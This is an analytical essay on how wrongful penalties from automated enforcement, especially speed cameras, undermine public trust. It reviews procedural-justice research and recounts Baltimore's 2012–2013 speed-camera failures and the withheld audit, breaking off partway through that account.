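# How visible errors in automated decision systems erode their legitimacy, and how trust recovers

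## Legitimacy, trust and the path from a camera reading to a fine

Public bodies in many countries use automated decision systems, software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. Some of this software learns from data, but much of it applies a fixed rule. Governments use it to calculate welfare debts, flag suspected fraud and fine drivers. The most familiar example is the enforcement camera, a roadside or vehicle-mounted device that detects a traffic offence and starts a penalty without an officer present. These systems process large numbers of cases cheaply, but some of their decisions are wrong. A visible error is a wrong decision that becomes known to the person affected or to the public. After such an error, even people who never received a wrong fine may stop accepting correct ones.

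In 2012 a speed camera in Baltimore recorded Daniel Doty's car at 38 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone, and the city fined him $40. The camera's images showed the car stopped at a red light with its brake lights on, The Baltimore Sun reported that December. Doty's ticket was a wrongful penalty, meaning a fine, debt or licence point imposed on someone who did not commit the offence or owe the money. An invalid penalty, by contrast, is one that an authority cancels because it did not meet a legal or technical requirement, whether or not the driver was speeding.

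Why can a few errors like this discredit a whole system, when police officers also make mistakes and keep their powers? And what leads people to accept a system's decisions again after they have stopped?

Arithmetic partly answers the question about small numbers. If a city issues 500,000 camera fines a year and gets 99.8 per cent of them right, it still fines 1,000 people wrongly. An officer who writes 1,000 tickets a year with the same accuracy wrongs two. The officer's two errors probably have separate causes, while a camera with a wrong setting repeats one mistake at one spot for weeks, and the drivers it catches can compare their cases. But to explain why some programmes survive such a discovery, we need to know what people believed about the authority beforehand.

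### Legitimacy and trust

Normative legitimacy concerns whether an authority's power is justified, whatever people believe. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. Residents may regard a lawful, accurate camera programme as a racket, or accept a camera that misreads one car in fifty because nobody has checked it. If someone checks that camera and publishes the result, perceived legitimacy rightly falls. A drop in public acceptance is therefore sometimes a harm to repair and sometimes a correction of misplaced trust.

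Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. They turn instead to philosophical theories of the state, which base legitimacy on consent, on reasons the public can share, or on democratic authorisation. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes about perceived legitimacy, which he calls recognition, and also separates it from performance. In his account, a system can work well and still face a legitimacy crisis. His main example is social media, where platforms greatly widened access to speech but people kept questioning the right of a few firms to set the rules.

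Trust is narrower than legitimacy and means willingness to rely on an authority because it seems competent, honest and well-meaning. A driver can think the transport department incompetent and still accept its right to fine speeders. Drivers can also lose one of the three beliefs behind trust and keep the others. Doty's ticket gives them reason to doubt the city's competence. If a city knew of such readings and kept quiet, they would have reason to doubt its honesty. Drivers doubt a city's goodwill when they suspect it installed the camera to raise money, and an accurate reading does not remove that suspicion.

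### Fair process and unwelcome decisions

*The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* starts from the premise that authorities can never satisfy everyone, because judges must find some defendants guilty and police must issue citations. Authorities still need continued acceptance from the people they disappoint. The leading explanation of how they get it is procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority makes its decisions. Its usual elements are being heard, neutral treatment, respect and trustworthy motives.

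In 1975, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker proposed that litigants' satisfaction depends on how fair they think the process was, independently of the result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, credit them with showing that fair procedure affects both how people react to an outcome and how they rate whoever was responsible for it. Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before the decision, from decision control, a say over the decision itself. Later studies found that process control matters more, and one found that only process control matters. Cameras give drivers less of it than a roadside stop does, because a driver who is stopped can at least say something before the officer writes the ticket, while a driver caught by a camera learns of the accusation by post.

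The social psychologist Gerald Leventhal offered a longer list in 1980, which *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) sets out as six rules. Consistency means similar treatment across people and over time. Bias suppression means preventing favouritism. Accuracy is the ability to reach decisions of objectively high quality, and correctability means having ways to correct wrong ones. Representation gives the people affected a part in the process, and ethicality requires the process to meet general standards of fairness and morality.

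On this list, a working camera does fairly well on consistency and bias suppression, because it applies one threshold to every car, whoever is driving. It does badly on representation. The case for its fairness therefore depends heavily on accuracy and, once accuracy fails in public, mostly on correctability. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has measured it in this form, but it would help explain why a few errors do so much damage to a device promoted mainly for its accuracy.

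Some evidence suggests that people judge accuracy separately from other aspects of fair process. In *Procedural Justice* (1996), a study of how organisations responded to a regulator, five facets of fair process, including correctability, combined into a single measure, but accuracy remained separate. Only one facet, the chief executives' sense of having had some control over the process, was associated with better compliance later. Motorists may respond differently from regulated executives, but the result suggests that a courteous letter may not make up for an inaccurate camera reading.

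The psychologist Tom Tyler tested these ideas on people's dealings with the police and courts. In the spring of 1984 he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and he focused on 652 who had had a substantial encounter in the previous year. Of these, 47 per cent had called the police for help, 31 per cent had been stopped by the police and 23 per cent had gone to court. Seven factors independently contributed to whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly: the effort to be fair, honesty, ethical conduct, the chance to state one's case, the quality of the decision, opportunities to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Honesty, good motives and decision quality closely resemble the three beliefs that make up trust.

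Tyler took the argument further in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, for which he interviewed 804 of the same residents again a year later. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991) summarizes the book's argument that people comply mostly because they think it right, and only partly out of self-interest. They think it right partly because they see the authority as legitimate, and legitimacy depends heavily on fair procedure. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler reports that personal morality had the strongest influence on compliance, with legitimacy second. The argument implies that an authority that follows fair procedures can keep public support through a run of unwelcome outcomes.

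Hamilton admires the book but points out that Tyler's causal models are only one way to explain the patterns in the data, and that other models might fit as well. The strongest evidence about cause also comes from the smallest sample, the 291 people in the second round of interviews who had had a substantial encounter with the authorities. Hamilton also doubts that fair procedure can hold off discontent indefinitely. She suggests that when people are short of food, freedom to complain about it may not be enough.

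It is still uncertain whether seeing the police as fair causes people to see them as legitimate. Pooled across some 150 samples, the correlation between the two is a respectable 0.4 or so, but mostly both answers come from the same person. Someone who already respects the police may remember an encounter as fairer than it was. Terpstra addressed this in *The Influence of Police Treatment and Decision-making on Perceptions of Procedural Justice* by sending observers to watch police encounters and interviewing the citizens straight afterwards. Across 218 encounters, fairer police behaviour did not lead citizens to perceive more fairness.

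Two recent experiments add to the doubt. In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), researchers gave 2,003 American adults written accounts of a traffic stop in which the officer's treatment of the driver varied. Better treatment went with higher perceived legitimacy but not with greater willingness to comply. The researchers also ran placebo tests, which check whether a story about fair treatment changes beliefs that the treatment itself should not affect. These tests and respondents' written answers weakened the causal claim. A Dutch replication, *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026), found the same link to legitimacy and a clear violation of one causal assumption. Many respondents said they would comply and trust the officer, whatever the officer's manner, because that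 is what one does.

Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the research in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and concluded that nobody had yet shown that fair treatment by police makes people obey the law, though they defend fair treatment as valuable in itself. For a camera programme that has lost public acceptance, the effect of fair process on perceived legitimacy matters more than its effect on obedience, and there is better evidence for it. But that evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity among police reformers would suggest, and nearly all of it concerns human officers.

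Legitimacy may also depend on more than fair procedure. In *Viewing Things Differently*, the criminologist Tankebe (2013) tested the idea that police legitimacy has four parts: lawfulness, fair procedure, fair distribution of burdens and benefits, and effectiveness. He also treated the feeling that one ought to obey as separate from legitimacy, whereas Tyler had made it part of the definition. Drivers may object that a camera lacks legal approval (lawfulness), that cameras cluster in poor districts (distribution), or that they don't make roads safer (effectiveness), and better appeals would answer none of these complaints. In *Beyond Procedural Justice*, Bottoms and Tankebe (2013) describe legitimacy as a continuing dialogue in which those in power claim it and the people under them respond. On that view, a city cannot settle the legitimacy of its cameras when it switches them on, because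 a visible error reopens the question.

### From a reading to a fine

Several parties handle a case between the camera reading and the fine arriving by post. The kind of error changes along the way, and so does the person who bears the burden of proof.

The path to a fine begins when a radar or laser beam, a sensor in the road surface or a pair of linked cameras registers a vehicle and the device photographs it. The typical error here is to attribute one vehicle's speed to another in the same photograph. With cameras that detect phone use or unfastened seat belts, software classifies the image and may misread it. The authority has not yet accused anyone, but it will have to defend whatever the device recorded.

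The system turns the signal into a speed by dividing distance by time, so an error in either makes the result wrong. A car travelling at a steady 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to pass between two linked cameras one kilometre apart. If the cameras' clocks disagree by one second, the system may record 35 seconds and calculate a speed of about 103 kilometres per hour. A two-second disagreement can give 106. Governments try to control this risk by calibrating each unit regularly and through type approval, which certifies that courts may accept a model of device as evidence. Because type approval covers the model, it is little evidence that a given unit was working on a given afternoon. English courts nevertheless presume that a device was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so in practice it is largely up to the driver, who has never had access to the machine,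 to raise a doubt.

The system then compares the measured speed with the speed limit in force. Limits change for roadworks, school hours and congestion, and someone has to make sure the camera's setting changes with the sign. If it doesn't, the fine can be wrong even when the measured speed is correct. Welfare software has the same weakness. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes agencies that routinely delayed putting new laws into their systems, which went on producing inaccurate decisions until the programmers caught up. The authority issuing the fine has to show which limit applied, and it holds the records that would reveal a mismatch.

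In many programmes, a person then checks the machine's output before a penalty goes out. With speed cameras this check can be quite strong. If a device takes two pictures half a second apart, a car at 38 miles per hour moves about eight and a half metres between them, and a car stopped at a red light doesn't move at all. Anyone who had looked at Doty's images with this in mind would have thrown the ticket out. But reviewers may not look carefully. Citron suspects automation bias, the tendency to assume that the computer is right, among the officials who reviewed matches to the American "No Fly" list of people barred from aircraft. More than half of the tens of thousands of matches that reached the government's screening centre between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications, though this doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to the reviewers' deference.

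The authority then sends a notice to the vehicle's registered owner, because the camera records the number plate and does not identify the driver. A misread or cloned plate, a recent sale or an old address will send the accusation to the wrong person. The burden now shifts to the recipient. In England the registered keeper must name the driver, and refusing to do so is a separate offence. In Maryland the owner is liable for the civil fine, but receives no licence points and can avoid the fine by showing that someone else was driving. People who have to answer an accusation need to know exactly what the authority thinks happened, and not all agencies tell them. Citron reports that one Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its health benefits in six months.

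Finally the owner pays or contests the fine. If he contests it, the standard of proof depends on the legal system. An English prosecutor must prove speeding beyond reasonable doubt, while a Maryland court needs only to find it more likely than not. Most cases never reach a hearing. Contesting a $40 ticket may cost a morning's wages, so a sensible person may well pay a fine he knows is wrong, and the payment then looks like an admission. Failure to respond is equally weak evidence of liability. Citron cites a report on child-support cases in Los Angeles County, where more than 70 per cent of paternity findings were made by default because the man never answered, and more than 20 per cent of those defaults involved innocent people.

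Those who do contest a decision face a decision-maker inclined to believe the computer. In one of Citron's cases, a federal system for tracing absent parents picked the wrong man for a $206,000 child-support debt, and he and his lawyer needed over two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake. An expert could expose the flaws in such a system at a hearing, but Citron thinks American courts would seldom require one. They usually weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit in the individual case. Deciphering software is expensive and the cost comes all at once, while the benefit is spread over many small cases. A driver with $40 at stake would have an even weaker claim to an expert. These obstacles also mean that an authority offering redress (refunds, removal of points, compensation, quashed convictions) only to those who complained will miss most of the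 people it wronged.

### What automation does to an agency's authority

In 2008, Citron proposed improving procedure through explanatory notices, records of how the software reached each result, and hearing officers who know that computers make mistakes. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) concluded that these changes didn't go deep enough.

Calo and Citron start from an old puzzle in American law. The Constitution gives the power to legislate to Congress, yet unelected agencies make rules and decide cases. The standard defence is that the world is too complicated for legislators, so they delegate to expert bodies that can use discretion and adapt as conditions change. Calo and Citron then look at what happens when agencies automate. In 2016 Arkansas replaced the nurses who assessed disabled people's need for home care with an algorithm, which cut an amputee's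 care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and the agency and its partners conceded that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect its errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse claimants of fraud, later reversed 64 per cent of the cases it reviewed, and promised $21 million in refunds. If agencies hold power because they are expert and flexible, they lose that justification when they hand their decisions to software they can neither explain nor adjust, since Congress could hire the software vendor itself.

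This is a claim about normative legitimacy, and it would hold even if the public never noticed. It also differs from the common complaint about outsourcing, because a human contractor can still know the subject, give reasons and respond to unusual cases.

The argument seems to fit a speed camera less well than it fits home care. Deciding whether a car exceeded 25 miles per hour takes little discretion, and few people want an officer's intuition in place of a measurement. But the argument does apply to the city that uses the camera. If a contractor owns the devices, processes the images and keeps the calibration records, and nobody at city hall can tell whether a disputed reading is sound, the city is punishing people through a system it doesn't understand.

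Calo and Citron acknowledge that their evidence comes from lawsuits, which may over-represent the worst systems or cover only a fraction of the bad ones. They want agencies to keep using technology, but to choose tools that add to their expertise. They accept that officials could in principle learn the systems they run and build them to preserve discretion, but after two decades of experience Calo and Citron are sceptical.

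## How drivers judge cameras that work correctly

The damage an error does depends partly on how well accepted the cameras were beforehand. In the 2000s the British government often said that between 70 and 90 per cent of drivers supported speed cameras as a road safety tool. But Wells (2008) reported in *Hands up who's a better than average driver?* that in September 2008 the president of the police superintendents' association was about to tell his members that cameras were one cause of the public's falling confidence in the police.

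Helen Wells, a criminologist at Keele University in England, thinks a driver can welcome cameras as protection from other people's driving and still resent being caught by one. One reason is that about 80 per cent of drivers believe they are better than average. Another is that the notice arrives a couple of weeks after the journey, when the driver knows he got home safely and hurt nobody. If Wells is right, polls on support for cameras may mostly measure what people think of cameras for other drivers.

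### Why consistency can seem unfair

For her doctoral research, reported in *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, Wells (2008) read internet forums about speed limits, ran focus groups with 29 drivers and sat in on 20 sessions of a speed awareness course, which the police offer some offenders instead of a fine and licence points. Only two of the focus groups consisted of convicted drivers. The others brought together new, experienced and professional drivers. A study like this can't measure how common a complaint is, and internet forums probably attract the angriest motorists, but it is a good way to find out what the complaints are.

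Many of these drivers thought cameras were too impartial, neutral and consistent. This fits poorly with the theory of procedural justice, which counts neutrality as a virtue. The drivers wanted someone to consider who they were and what was happening at the time. They would have preferred to talk to a police officer, whom they expected to judge how dangerous the driving was and charge only people who posed a serious risk.

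Drivers caught speeding in England have little to argue about, because speeding is a strict-liability offence and they are guilty whether or not they meant to speed. Cooper (2010), in *Mechanical Law Enforcement*, points out that a driver may be penalised without dealing with a single person, and that the camera records nothing about the weather, the traffic or how long the speeding lasted. Police guidelines allowed some leniency by suggesting tickets only from 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, but this was the same for everyone, and these drivers wanted somebody to consider their own case.

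They also objected to being treated as criminals. *Getting around and getting on* (Wells, 2015), a later review, describes drivers who thought of themselves as law-abiding and assumed that meaning to obey the law would keep them out of trouble. Under strict liability, their intentions no longer protected them. *Individualism and identity* (Wells and Wills, 2009) found the same clash in arguments against cameras. Opponents presented themselves as ordinary people resisting an oppressive state and pointed to other groups they thought deserved the attention more.

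The authorities could make this worse. Cooper describes a leaflet that Northumbria Police enclosed with the first notice to a vehicle's registered keeper, before anyone had established who was driving. In it, the police told the reader that he had been caught breaking the law and called speeding "an incredibly stupid thing to do". Cooper would rather the police invited drivers to give their account before the formal process begins. He concedes that few excuses would change the legal result, but expects drivers who have had their say to feel less resentful. That is plausible, though he does not test it.

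Consistency means treating like cases alike. The camera system classifies cases by speed, but drivers also consider the circumstances. Someone who did 36 mph on an empty road at dawn doesn't think he should be treated like someone who did 36 past a school at three in the afternoon. Wells, quoted by Cooper, concludes that people judge the system less by how accurately it detects offences than by whether it seems to criminalise "the 'right' people".

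Wells's comparison with number-plate recognition cameras supports this. These cameras read plates and check them against databases of, for example, uninsured or stolen vehicles. They also check ordinary motorists, but the British authorities deliberately marketed them as a way to catch real criminals, and Wells finds that they met far less resistance than speed cameras did. She adds that researchers had done little polling on them, so the evidence for this contrast is thin. If she is right, a large group of drivers had not accepted speed cameras even though the cameras measured speed correctly.

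### Surveys of Australian drivers

Some drivers value a camera's neutrality. Bates, Allen and Watson (2016), in *The influence of the elements of procedural justice and speed camera enforcement*, surveyed 237 young novice drivers about mobile cameras and about point-to-point cameras, which measure average speed between two places. They asked about all four elements of procedural justice, including voice, the chance to be heard. Only neutrality was related to reported speeding for both camera types, and drivers who perceived more neutrality reported speeding less often.

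One possible reason young Australians welcome what Wells's drivers complained of is that they see a device that responds only to speed as an improvement on officers who single them out. *Exploring Young Drivers' Perceptions of Procedurally Just Policing* (2021) reports on focus groups with 31 drivers aged 17 to 25 in Queensland and Victoria, who did not think the police treated them neutrally. They felt that officers picked on them for their provisional licence plates, for being male and for the cars they drove. This explanation is only a guess, because it combines two studies of different people. Bates and colleagues also relied on what drivers reported about their own speeding at one time, so those who speed a lot may simply have decided that the cameras are unfair.

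*Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared camera and police fines for using a phone at the wheel. In 2022, Australian cameras detected 312,945 of these offences, while officers detected 49,397. Software picks out suspicious images, and a person checks them before a fine goes out. The researchers asked 292 drivers to imagine receiving such a fine, once from an officer and once through a camera, and to rate both on a scale from 1 to 5.

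Drivers rated police higher than cameras on most questions. They gave police 4.12 for fairness and cameras 3.87, a small gap of 0.22 standard deviations. The gaps were somewhat larger for listening (0.30), politeness (0.32) and respect (0.34). Ratings did not differ significantly for trustworthy motives or the chance to express one's views. Only three drivers had received a phone fine through a camera and six from an officer, so the survey mostly measured expectations. The researchers recruited through social media and among psychology students, and nearly two-thirds of the sample were women.

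Police also scored higher than cameras on the item most relevant to accuracy, confidence that the decision would be correct (3.92 against 3.63 out of 5). The cameras' score is still respectable, but if drivers favoured cameras for their accuracy, one would expect cameras to score higher on this item at least. The result may not apply to speed cameras, because deciding whether the object in someone's hand is a phone takes more interpretation than measuring speed.

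Truelove and colleagues also interviewed 26 Queensland police officers, whose accounts suggest that roadside stops are less flexible than drivers imagine. Officers typically asked drivers whether there was an emergency, but several said they never let anyone off with a warning because the police classify phone use as a life-or-death offence. One driver claimed his mother-in-law had just died, but when the officer asked for her name and the hospital, he gave up and told the officer to write the ticket. An officer's willingness to listen may still make the penalty easier to accept, as procedural justice theory predicts, but in these accounts it rarely changed the outcome.

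*How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy* (Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026), the largest of the surveys, compared two types of speed camera. It covered 1,168 Australian drivers, a third of whom had received a speeding ticket in the previous five years. The survey adapted Tankebe's four-part model of legitimacy and measured fair procedure with two statements: that cameras use rules which are fair to everyone, and that the authorities can correct unfair decisions. The average score was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 4, just below the midpoint of 2.5. The statements were about cameras in general and did not mention malfunctions, so drivers seem to have little goodwill toward cameras even before one makes an error.

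Drivers rated the outcomes of visible cameras as fairer than those of hidden ones (2.78 against 2.50, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations). They also thought visible cameras were much more effective at preventing speeding and making roads safer (4.50 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale, or 0.75 standard deviations). About a third of drivers gave hidden cameras the lowest possible rating for effectiveness, while only a tenth gave it to visible ones. Hiding a camera doesn't make it measure speed less accurately, so accuracy can't explain the gap. Drivers may also be wrong about effectiveness. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a trial in which the authorities switched from visible to hidden cameras, with signs warning of them in the area, and speeding, crashes and deaths all fell.

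In the same survey, people who thought the speeding law reflected their moral values, or who felt they ought to obey it, reported speeding less. Views about the fairness and effectiveness of the cameras did not significantly predict speeding once the researchers accounted for these beliefs about the law. Again, all the answers come from a single questionnaire, and people who like to drive fast may adjust their opinion of the law to suit. But if the pattern is causal, a scandal could badly damage acceptance of the cameras without changing how most people drive, as long as they still respected the speed limit.

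### Adding a fair-process letter to the fine

An authority can show drivers the courtesy that a camera can't by sending a better letter. Bates, Bennett and colleagues, in *Queensland Speeding Engagement Trial*, set out a plan to test this approach in a randomised trial, run in Queensland in 2017. All the drivers had received a camera-detected speeding fine in late August or early September. The researchers randomly assigned batches of notices, and in the final sample 8,209 drivers got an extra letter with the fine while 7,946 got only the usual notice.

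The letter told drivers how many people speed-related crashes killed and injured on Queensland's roads, and what the police were doing about it. It explained how the authorities set speed limits to reduce serious collisions and where the money from camera fines went, including road improvements, safety education and blood products for the health service. It was meant to convey good motives, neutrality and respect. Because it could not offer a conversation, it gave drivers little voice, which Wells's drivers missed most.

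Over the next 12 months, drivers aged 25 and over who had received the letter were 11 per cent less likely to get another speeding fine than those who had not. The letter made no detectable difference to younger drivers' speeding, or to other traffic offences at any age. The letter was assigned at random and the outcome came from official records, so this is better evidence on behaviour than any of the surveys. It is also relevant to Nagin and Telep's 2020 conclusion that nobody had yet shown that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law.

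The study doesn't quite overturn that conclusion. The original plan was to measure drivers' opinions of the police and of speed enforcement as well as their reoffending, but the results published in 2023 cover only offences, so we don't know whether the letter made the fine seem fairer. The letter may have worked because it reminded people that speeding kills. The notices also went to registered owners, some of whom may have passed the fine on to whoever was driving.

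A British programme offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Wells used ideas from procedural justice and behavioural research to write a letter for police to send to keepers of vehicles that appeared to be uninsured. According to Keele University's *Improving the policing of roads*, 65 per cent of recipients had insurance 35 days later, a 35 per cent increase on the control group. However, Keele wrote the document to show the impact of its own research, and a letter telling people that their insurance has lapsed would probably have some effect however it was worded.

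### Cameras as an alternative to police stops

In the United States, campaigners have begun to present the absence of an officer as an advantage of traffic cameras, because police stop Black drivers disproportionately and some stops turn violent. Ralph, Barajas and colleagues (2022) tested this argument in *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?*, a survey of 1,468 American adults. Some read that a camera programme was meant to reduce racial bias and minimise interactions with police, and others read a shorter description of how the cameras would work. Support was 71 per cent in the first group and 57 per cent in the second (Rutgers, *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases*).

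That is an odds ratio of 1.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.18), so the effect is probably real but could be quite small or very large. The argument failed to persuade some groups, although it provoked no backlash among white respondents, conservatives or people who approve of racial profiling. The longer text may have helped simply by giving a reason for the cameras, since the comparison group read none. Still, the experiment shows that people's beliefs about a camera's purpose can change their support for it, even when the device stays the same.

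*The end of speed traps and ticket quotas*, by Ralph, Barajas and colleagues, reports that suspicion that cameras exist to make money, by contrast, goes together with opposition to cameras and distrust of government. Sixty per cent of respondents thought cameras were mostly about revenue, according to Streetsblog California's *Four Ways to Build a Better Automated Enforcement Program*. The researchers also tested a text explaining that camera revenue falls over time because few drivers reoffend. Streetsblog says that readers of this text were two and a half times more likely to support cameras, but this is probably an odds ratio, in which case support rose by much less than the figure suggests.

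Respondents' written comments link the suspicion to where cameras are placed. They disliked cameras at the foot of a steep hill, at the edge of a school zone or just after a change in the speed limit, though a camera can be accurate in any of these places. Kelcie Ralph, who led the research, thinks winning support for cameras will be easier than keeping it.

### What an accuracy failure would damage

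Procedural justice theory suggests that drivers' acceptance of cameras depends on neutrality and accuracy. If so, an accuracy failure weakens a main reason for accepting them. An officer who makes a mistake can still gain some acceptance by having listened politely.

There is better evidence that drivers judge cameras by their neutrality than by their accuracy. Neutrality matters to young Australian drivers, and an argument about reducing bias won over some Americans. A camera that adds five miles per hour to every car's speed is neutral but inaccurate. If only one camera in a city does this, it breaches neutrality too, because drivers on that street are fined for speeds that go unpunished elsewhere. The findings on accuracy are discouraging. Drivers had less confidence in a phone-detection camera's decisions than in an officer's, and Wells thinks people don't judge speed cameras by how accurately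 they detect speeding.

Her account suggests that errors can do harm in a different way. Many drivers accept cameras because they expect the cameras to catch someone else. A ticket like Daniel Doty's, for a car standing at a red light, shows them that careful driving is no protection, and they may then side with the drivers who already resented the cameras. The resentful drivers also get a better argument, because more people will listen to a man who says the machine got it wrong than to one who says he was only doing 36.

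None of the studies so far can settle which account is right, because none of them told participants about a wrongful penalty and measured the effect on their views. Wells's focus groups and internet forums can reveal a reason for resentment but not how much acceptance depends on it. The Australian surveys relate opinions to each other, or to reported speeding, at a single time. The two randomised studies could in principle have tested the effect. Ralph's team could have described an error to only some respondents, and the Queensland researchers could have varied what the letter said about the camera's reliability, but they were asking other questions.

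A useful experiment would have each driver read about one of two cameras, both of which recorded cars as going five miles per hour faster than they were. One camera fined people who were under the limit, and the other fined people who really were speeding. If acceptance depends on accuracy, both stories should reduce it by a similar amount. If Wells is right, the first should reduce it far more.

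## Baltimore: a hidden audit, a closed programme and a restart

When Daniel Doty got his ticket, Baltimore had one of the largest camera programmes in North America. A contractor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, had run it since autumn 2009. By 2012 the city had 83 speed cameras and 81 red-light cameras. The speed cameras issued about 700,000 $40 tickets in fiscal year 2012. Under Maryland law, the speed cameras could ticket only drivers going at least 12 mph over the limit.

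In November 2012 The Baltimore Sun reported that some of these drivers had not been speeding. Its reporters used road markings to measure how far each vehicle moved between the two time-stamped pictures on its ticket. One truck got a ticket for doing 70 mph in a 35 mph zone. At that speed it would have covered about 51 feet in the half-second between the pictures, but the Sun found it had moved 30 feet at most, which puts its speed at no more than about 41 mph. NBC Chicago's *Xerox Issued 1,000s of Bogus Speeding Tickets in Baltimore* quotes the calculation. The city and Xerox had known of complaints about that camera since February, before most of the tickets the Sun examined.

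Throughout 2012 city officials put the error rate at "less than a quarter of one percent". Mayor Stephanie Rawlings-Blake defended the cameras by pointing out that Washington's took in about three times as much money, according to Claims Journal's *Councilman Wants Review of Baltimore Speed Cameras* (2012). That comparison may reassure drivers who think the city is greedy, but it doesn't address the complaint of a driver who was ticketed while under the limit.

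Doty's stopped car made the problem easy to understand. Calvert (2012) reported in *City issued speed camera ticket to motionless car* that the camera that ticketed Doty was the seventh the Sun had caught giving false readings. A police officer had signed the ticket, swearing that the car was speeding "based on inspection of the recorded images". On 14 December the city dropped the case before Doty, a lawyer, could present it, and the judge refused to award him costs. He told the ABA Journal (*City Dismisses $40 Speeding Ticket re Litigator's Motionless Car*) that he suspected the city had put him last on the list so that the other drivers in court wouldn't hear his story.

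The same day, Xerox told a mayoral task force that five cameras, including the one that caught Doty, had an error rate of 5.2 per cent, and that it had taken them out of use. It put the rate at the other cameras below half of one per cent. The five had issued at least 15,000 tickets, according to the Sun's *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors* (2012). At that error rate, about 780 of those tickets would have been wrong, but Baltimore's transport director said the city would void or refund about 350.

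### How false readings became fines

Xerox blamed "radar effects", meaning that surfaces reflect, bend or absorb the radar beam. The city's inspector general later gave a fuller account, which TheNewspaper, a website hostile to traffic cameras, quotes in *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*. Trucks with large flat backs registered speeds far above their real ones when the camera stood at certain angles to them. Cars waiting at red lights got tickets because several vehicles were in view and traffic was crossing in front of them. This fits Doty's video, which shows cars passing on the cross street. Auditors from the engineering consultancy URS also found that the pictures often contained several vehicles, that many tickets had gone to the wrong vehicle, and that cameras were often badly positioned.

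Radar operators have long known about such effects, and Xerox's letter to the city, quoted in Reason's *Manufacturer*, described all of these errors as "identifiable by review", so the review should have caught them. Xerox said that its staff checked every ticket twice before a police officer saw it. The police department said that one officer typically reviewed 1,000 to 1,200 tickets a day. The inspector general calculated that two officers each spent about three hours a day on a combined 2,500 tickets, or roughly nine seconds per ticket. Some did it on overtime, after a full shift.

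In nine seconds, an officer who is looking for it can probably notice that a car hasn't moved, but can't measure how far a truck has travelled. Officers had been swearing to speeds that they had little means of checking. The city said in December 2012 that it had only recently adopted a check like the Sun's for suspicious tickets, and that it was still considering whether to paint lines on the road to make distances easier to judge.

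### Payment per ticket

Xerox received $19.20 of every $40 fine paid, so it earned as much from a wrongful ticket as from a correct one, and nothing from a ticket its reviewers rejected. If one ticket in ten was wrong in the 2012 fiscal year, as the later audit suggested, and every driver had paid, Xerox would have received about $1.3 million from drivers who owed nothing.

The inspector general called this a "bounty system" and concluded that it gave contractors a reason to put volume ahead of quality control. TheNewspaper also says that the contractors knew about the false readings and sent the tickets anyway, expecting most people to pay to avoid going to court. The passages it quotes from the inspector general are better evidence that the incentive existed than that the contractors acted with this motive.

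Maryland's governor, Martin O'Malley, said in December 2012 that state law already barred paying camera contractors by ticket volume, but Baltimore and several counties did so anyway. The law's old wording applied to a contractor that "operates" a camera system, which may have left room to argue that the city was the operator and the contractor only processed the tickets.

The payment scheme probably weakened a review that would have been poor anyway, but it is hard to say how many of the errors it caused. Nobody ran the same cameras under a flat fee for comparison, and the police officers, who got no share of the fines, approved the same bad tickets. The city also had its own reasons to want many tickets. *Baltimore, Maryland Looks To Revive Traffic Cameras*, TheNewspaper's article on a city council inquiry, reports talk in early 2013 that the city was "losing a million dollars a month"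 while the cameras were down. Officials discussed a bonus that the next contractor could have earned even if it issued up to 250 wrong tickets a month.

### The replacement contractor and the shutdown

Brekford, a local company that asked for only $11.20 per ticket, took over in January 2013. It inherited cameras it couldn't run, because Xerox had removed its own software. Baltimore Brew (2013) reported that the city then agreed to pay $2.2 million for 72 Brekford cameras without realising that the company was struggling to get its software working on the existing equipment. In April it emerged that one camera was programmed with the wrong speed limit, and the city cancelled 590 tickets.

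The cameras stopped issuing tickets on 15 April 2013, according to the Baltimore City Department of Transportation's notice *Department Of Transportation To Temporarily Suspend Enforcement Operations Of The ATVES Program* (2013). The department blamed the change of contractor and two clerical mistakes, one about the speed limit on a street called The Alameda and the other about the payment options printed on tickets. WYPR's *Report Finds Incompetence Doomed City Speed Camera Program* dates the programme's closure to December 2013, but that is when the city ended Brekford's contract.

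The city spent the rest of the year trying to revive the system. Tests found defective radar in some cameras and preventable error rates as high as 30 per cent in some weeks, according to a Sun article reposted on the Good Sam Community forum. The city's spending board voted four to one to pay Brekford $600,000 to leave, WYPR reported. The city later sold many of the cameras back to the company for $32,000, according to CBS News' *Baltimore Sells Back Speed Cameras At Bargain-Basement Price*.

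### The withheld audit

The city had hired URS in February 2013, partly to find out how accurate the system had been under Xerox. URS checked 933 tickets using much the same method as the Sun. These were roughly the first 26 that each of 37 cameras had issued after 15 May 2012. *Maryland*, another TheNewspaper article, reports that URS judged 10.6 per cent of the tickets wrong and another 25.6 per cent questionable. Twelve cameras made no errors, while 13 had error rates of 10 per cent or more, including one on Loch Raven Boulevard that was wrong 58 per cent of the time.

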